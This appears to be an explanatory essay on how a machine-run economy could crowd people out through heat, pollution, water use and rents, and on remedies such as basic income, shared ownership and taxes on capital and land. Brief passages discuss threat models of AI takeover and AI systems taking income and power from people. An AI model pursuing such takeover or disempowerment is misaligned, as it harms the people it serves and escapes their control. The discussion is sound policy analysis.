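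A machine economy could therefore avoid much of the heating by running on wind and well-placed solar panels, but these would need a lot of space. If panels receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and turn a fifth of it into electricity, generating 1,200 terawatts would take about 30 million square kilometres of panels, roughly the area of Africa.

Heat is also a reason for machines to move into space, where they can spread out and radiate it away. But the move might come too late for people, because many machines can work at temperatures that would kill a person. The heat would have to rise well past what people can bear before it hindered the machines much. Each factory is also affected by only a tiny part of the warming it causes.

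Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back if industrial growth were killing them. He thinks they could die passively only if they lost all their power almost at once, so he expects an AI takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. The heat example supports part of his objection, because dangerous warming would take years to build up and anyone could see it coming. But people also saw warming from carbon dioxide coming, and they have been slow to act on it. By the time they agreed to fight the machines, they might depend on them for food and electricity.

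### Air, water and farmland

Machines would have difficulty using up the oxygen in the air. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, enough for eight billion people to breathe for more than 400,000 years even if plants stopped producing any. If machines destroyed the world's plants, people would run out of food long before they ran out of oxygen. Burning every proven reserve of coal, oil and gas would use well under 1 percent of the oxygen.

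Polluted air is a nearer danger. Suppose a filter costs a factory $1 million a year and prevents $50 million worth of illness and crop damage nearby. If the factory does not have to pay for the damage, it saves money by leaving out the filter. Today's factories have the same incentive, but their owners and regulators breathe the air too. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. If the ozone layer were lost, a machine economy might need only tougher plastics and paint.

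Machines use water mainly for cooling, and they could use it up by evaporation. Getting rid of 1,200 terawatts of heat this way would take about 15,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, nearly four times what people now take from rivers, lakes and wells for all purposes. Machines near the coast could use seawater, and others could use air. Some processes, such as making chips, need extremely pure water, but the factories purify it themselves. A machine company would therefore lose little if a river became too salty or toxic for drinking or irrigation.

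Farmland is especially exposed because crops need light, water and tolerable temperatures all at once. Chuang Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2017 that each degree Celsius of global warming reduces average yields of maize by about 7.4 percent and of wheat by about 6 percent, unless farmers adapt. Dust from mines can settle on leaves, and very large solar farms could change where rain falls. A farmer could lose her harvest to these effects while keeping full legal rights to her land. She might be unable to sue over the heat, because it would have come from millions of machines and no single owner would have caused enough of it to be worth suing.

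## What could keep a place for people, and what it would cost in growth

No single policy protects people against every loss. A basic income does not save crops from the heat, and clean air does not pay the rent. Economists and AI researchers have proposed remedies that work in different ways:

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Income transfers | Wages below subsistence | The government pays people enough for necessities |
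| Broad ownership of AI capital | Lost wages and dilution | Everyone holds shares in machine companies |
| Taxes on capital | Dilution | The government takes part of the machines' wealth or profits and pays it to people |
| Taxes on land and other fixed resources | Rising rents | The government collects the rent and pays it to people |
| Land and energy reserved for people | Being outbid | The law keeps machine companies from buying or renting them |
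| Limits on by-product harm | Heat and pollution | Producers pay for damage or stop at a fixed limit |
| Support for industries that serve people | Closing supply chains and a weak political voice | Some companies keep a commercial interest in human customers |

Most ways of keeping a place for people slow growth somewhat, because resources used for people's food and houses cannot be used to build machines. The loss stays small if people take a fixed amount, but compounds if they take a fixed share of the surplus, as in the economy that grew by 27 percent a year instead of 30.

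### Paying people or giving them shares

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. In the earlier example, when workers and capital multiply 100-fold, output per person rises from $400 a day to about $15,900. The cost of a person's needs rises from $25 a day to about $141, mostly because of land. Providing for everyone then takes less than 1 percent of output, down from about 6 percent. This supports Korinek's view that a "small sliver" of the extra output would be enough.

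The payment has to keep up with the cost of living. Rents in that example rise as fast as output, so a payment fixed in dollars would soon be too small, while one set as a share of output would keep pace.

In their September 2026 survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues write that no country has permanently adopted a basic income. The Marshall Islands has come close. In November 2025 it began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months, from a trust fund set up under an agreement with the United States. That is too little to live on, and because the money comes largely from abroad, the scheme is weak evidence that a country could support its people by taxing its own machines.

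Universal basic capital gives people shares instead of cash. The survey describes a 2025 proposal by M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, in which large companies would have to transfer part of their shares to a public fund that gives everyone an equal stake. Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell such stakes, because ownership would soon become concentrated again. The income from shares grows with the machine economy, so nobody has to vote for an increase every year. But the public fund's stake still shrinks if companies pay their AI managers in new shares.

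The United States has adopted a very small version. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that hold American shares. By the child's eighteenth birthday, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 at a return of 7 percent a year, or about $26,600 at 20 percent, and neither sum would provide an income to live on.

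### What the 2026 survey finds

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in five scenarios. They judge each policy mainly by whether it reduces inequality in the long run, and they assume the government pays out any tax revenue as a basic income.

| Scenario | Where income goes | Which policies work |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool | People keep a stable share for their work | Universal basic capital, taxes on capital and permits for building machines work best. Taxes on land, energy and consumption have weaker effects |
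| AI fully automates some essential tasks | People earn well in the tasks that remain | The same |
| AI automates all essential tasks | Nearly all income goes to owners of computers, robots and other physical capital | The same, but universal basic capital is the only one that also spreads ownership |
| People and independent AI systems run separate economies side by side | AI systems receive a growing share | No firm answer, because people's fate depends on how the AI systems behave |
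| AI systems take over | AI systems decide what people get | The survey sets this scenario aside |

The least effective policy in the survey is a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process. It could reduce inequality at first, while AI companies earn high profits, but it would raise little once almost all income went to the owners of hardware.

Inequality is an imperfect measure of whether people have enough to live on. Suppose one person has an income of 10, another has 1,000, and each needs 30. A payment of 30 to both gives the poorer person enough to live on but leaves the gap between them at 990. The payment alone therefore has no effect on the survey's main measure, which depends on such gaps.

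The survey also presents its ranking with confidence only for scenarios in which people still own the machines. Once AI systems keep part of the income for themselves, the total left for people can shrink even if a government divides it more equally.

### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel argue that a global, progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. When nearly all income comes from capital, a tax on wages raises almost nothing. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People would have spent about half of what they leave to their heirs had they lived as long as they planned, so an inheritance tax discourages saving less than other capital taxes do.

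They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it does today. Growth in rich countries now depends mainly on technology that saves labour. If machines could build more machines without workers, lower saving would reduce the growth rate itself.

Albrecht objects that workers could end up paying the tax. Suppose savers want a return of 4 percent and the government takes half of all returns. They will pay for a new machine only if it earns at least 8 percent before tax, so nobody will build machines that would earn between 4 and 8 percent. In the bakery, a third oven raised the wage from $120 to $140 a day. If the tax makes that oven unprofitable, the wage stays at $120. A global tax keeps investors from moving their money abroad, but they can still spend it instead of saving it.

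The objection is strong while machines still make workers more productive, and that period could last for decades. It weakens once a robot can do everything a baker does, because a tax that reduces the number of robots then reduces the baker's competition. The main drawback of the tax at that point is slower growth. Even before robots can do that, a worker who loses $20 a day in wages because of the tax is better off if she receives more than $20 a day from the tax revenue.

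A tax on profits may also leave some business decisions unchanged. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that keeps 70 percent of its profit automates as much as one that keeps all of it, because the choice that earns most before tax also earns most after tax. A charge on each robot changes that choice. This result leaves open Albrecht's question of whether savers will provide the money in the first place.

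American law has recently moved away from taxing machines. The July 2025 law that created the children's accounts also permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate labour committee recommended a robot tax in a report, not a bill.

### Taxing land instead

A tax on land avoids Albrecht's problem because nobody has to save to produce land. Suppose a machine company will pay at most $400 a day to rent a plot, and the government takes $300 of that. The landlord can't pass the tax on, because the company would refuse to pay more and leaving the plot empty would earn nothing. The company still pays $400, so it builds the same factory.

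In the earlier example with 100 times as many workers, if the government taxed away all land rent and divided it equally, a landless worker would receive about $3,180 a day on top of her $80 wage. A family with an average amount of land would get back as much as it paid, so the tax would not force it to sell.

That example gives land 20 percent of all income. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together currently earn no more than about 5 percent, while American taxes come to about 25 percent of GDP. A government can't take more than the whole rent, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it earned. It also has to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time first.

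Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend changing taxes as the economy changes. While people still do most of the consuming, they favour a consumption tax, which doesn't discourage saving because it takes the same share whether people spend now or later. Raising as much revenue as the United States does today would require a consumption tax rate of about 37.5 percent. Taxes on AI services fit this stage if they apply only to final customers, not to companies that use AI to produce something else.

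Later, AI systems may absorb most output without buying anything that a consumption tax covers. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version, the best yearly tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent.

One way to get this result is to assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Let *K* be the machines' starting capital, *r* the return on it, *τ* the fraction that people take each year and *ρ* their discount rate. Consumption starts at *τK* and grows at *r* − *τ*, so its total value to people is

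ln(*τK*) ÷ *ρ* + (*r* − *τ*) ÷ *ρ*²

A higher tax raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when *τ* = *ρ*, whatever the return. If capital earned 20 percent a year, a 4 percent tax would cut its growth to 16 percent. After 50 years the capital would be about 1,700 times its original size instead of 9,100 times. The tax revenue would also grow by 16 percent a year, but it would support people indefinitely only if the cost of their needs rose no faster.

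Suppose that machines own most capital and produce 1,000 units a year. Land earns 50 of these, and capital worth 4,750 earns the other 950. People spend 100, and machines reinvest the rest.

| Tax | Revenue now | Revenue if the machine economy doubles but people's spending does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any tax on wages | 0 | 0 |
| 37.5% on consumption | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| All land rent | 50 | 100 |
| 4% of capital each year | 190 | 380 |

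The consumption tax only moves money between people, while the capital tax and land rent can draw on what machines own. If land's share of income rose to 20 percent, land rent would come to 200 units, overtaking the 160 that the capital tax would raise.

Taxing land also has less of an advantage over taxing capital in a growth-maximising economy. A machine that owned land would have spent the rent on more robots, so growth falls when people receive that rent and consume it. A machine that reinvests everything, whatever the return, would not save less because of a capital tax. The two taxes would therefore slow growth by about the same amount for each unit that people consume. A land tax would still be harder to escape, because nobody can move land abroad.

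### Reserving resources and limiting harm

Money may not be enough to keep a place for people if machines can always outbid them. A law that kept computers off the tenant family's plot would remove the company's offer of 2 units of food a year, so the family could keep the plot for the 1 unit it can spare. The landlord would receive 1 unit less a year. In Epoch AI's formula, with the same exponents as before, reserving half of all land that machines would otherwise use lowers output by about 13 percent (0.5^0.2 ≈ 0.87). Reserving energy for people would take a smaller share from machines. If machines used 1,200 terawatts, the roughly 20 terawatts that people use today would be less than 2 percent of the total.

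Harm from by-products needs a different rule, because a secure supply of land and energy does not keep the air cool or clean. If a factory had to pay for $50 million of damage it caused, it would install a $1 million filter that would prevent it. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), research on AI taxes has focused on revenue and on sharing the gains, and has not systematically matched taxes to particular harms.

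A charge is weaker protection against heat than a fixed ceiling on energy use, because a rich machine company might pay it, especially if the government based the charge on what poor people's crops would sell for. A ceiling would hold however much companies could pay. Once energy use reached the ceiling, the economy could grow only by using energy more efficiently or by moving into space.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, combines such limits with payments to people. As Growiec and colleagues describe it, countries would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and computing hardware. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the government would pay the proceeds to citizens. Growiec and colleagues compare this to a capital tax that funds a basic income, but they think it would be harder to evade because companies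 pay before they build. The plan is only a proposal. It would reduce growth more than the other remedies, since a cap stops companies from building more machines even when they have the money.

### Industries that need people as customers

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch proposes strengthening industries such as healthcare and farming, which he calls the human economy. A hospital company loses its customers if people die, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for rules that keep them alive. Critch wants people to gain influence over the regulators who matter to them, as tobacco and oil companies have often done. He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry.

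Critch co-founded a healthcare company, so he has a stake in this idea, although he says his worries about AI led him to start the company. The plan might keep supply chains open and give people allies, but the hospital's patients still need money. If they could no longer pay, its owners would do better to sell the building to a machine company. Such industries therefore also need income transfers or shared ownership. The industries might not need to be large, since American farms produce only about 1 percent of GDP and still win generous subsidies. But farmers also vote, and their influence might not last if votes stopped mattering.

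### Could a generous country be outgrown?

A country that supports its people could end up with a smaller economy than one that reinvests everything. Being smaller is dangerous if a larger rival can use its size to attack or coerce, but many small countries live safely beside large ones.

Suppose a country can defend itself as long as its economy is at least a third the size of its rival's. If it gives people a tenth of its surplus, it grows by 27 percent a year while its rival grows by 30 percent, and its economy falls below a third of the rival's size after about 47 years. If it gives them a fixed amount, as in the example that left the economy only a tenth smaller, it stays safe. So a country could protect its people without weakening its defence much if it kept their consumption from rising with output, but they would miss most of the gains from growth.

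The threshold of a third is only an illustration. North Korea's economy is well under 1 percent the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons help it deter an attack. But such deterrence works only while the larger country cannot destroy or intercept the weapons, and a vastly larger machine economy might make that possible.

Taxing capital can drive investors to put new money in other countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and she puts all her earnings into the other country, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. If capital earns 100 percent, she needs no more than a year. Robot factories would not need to be near skilled workers, and some could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's control.

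Other countries can threaten a tax haven today because its small population keeps its economy small. A haven where robots did the work would not have that limit. If a country with a tenth of the world's capital grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else kept to a cap of 10 percent, it would own half of all capital in about 13 years. Sanctions would have to come before the country became strong enough to ignore them.

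An agreement between states would remove the threat if it covered every country that could grow this large and each could check that the others were complying. Checking would be easier because large factories and power stations are hard to hide. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI could make cheating easier to detect and promises of punishment more credible.

The closest thing to such an agreement on capital is the global minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinational companies, which more than 130 countries backed in 2021. In January 2026, after American pressure, they agreed to exempt companies based in the United States from its main international rules, though other countries can still tax the profits those companies earn on their territory. Governments can evidently coordinate to some extent, but a powerful country can win an exemption, and exempting the country with the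 most machines would defeat the purpose of a global capital tax.

### Would people still have the power to insist?

Governments have to keep enforcing these rules after they no longer need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and human police can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and they could help a government predict protests and stop them early.

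Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can use it to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It remained a democracy after finding large oil deposits in 1969, but its democracy was already stable, and its government still needs Norwegians' taxes and work.

Redistribution could make people more dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when citizens live on government payments, the government gains economic leverage over them. A government can also change these payments easily. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he had the power to do so, though Alaskans could still vote him out.

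Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy can survive without labour. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed, and that AI may give many people that ability, for example by helping them engineer viruses. They want people to have enough power to demand a say but not enough to destroy the world, and they compare designing such a system to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. The argument from destructive power is the weakest part of their case, because a person who can release a virus threatens her neighbours as well as the government, and a government with machine police would have good reason to take that ability away.

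The case for spreading ownership is stronger than the case for a basic income, which leaves the machines with their existing owners. Shares that carry votes could give people some control over what the machines do. People would still need courts to enforce those votes, so this works best if they acquire the shares while governments still depend on the public.

Korinek notes that the law also currently reserves some positions of power for people, including those of politicians, judges and company officers. He expects that more and more places may allow AI company officers because AI officers are more efficient. Other governments might then relax their own rules to keep companies from leaving, as in the production web.
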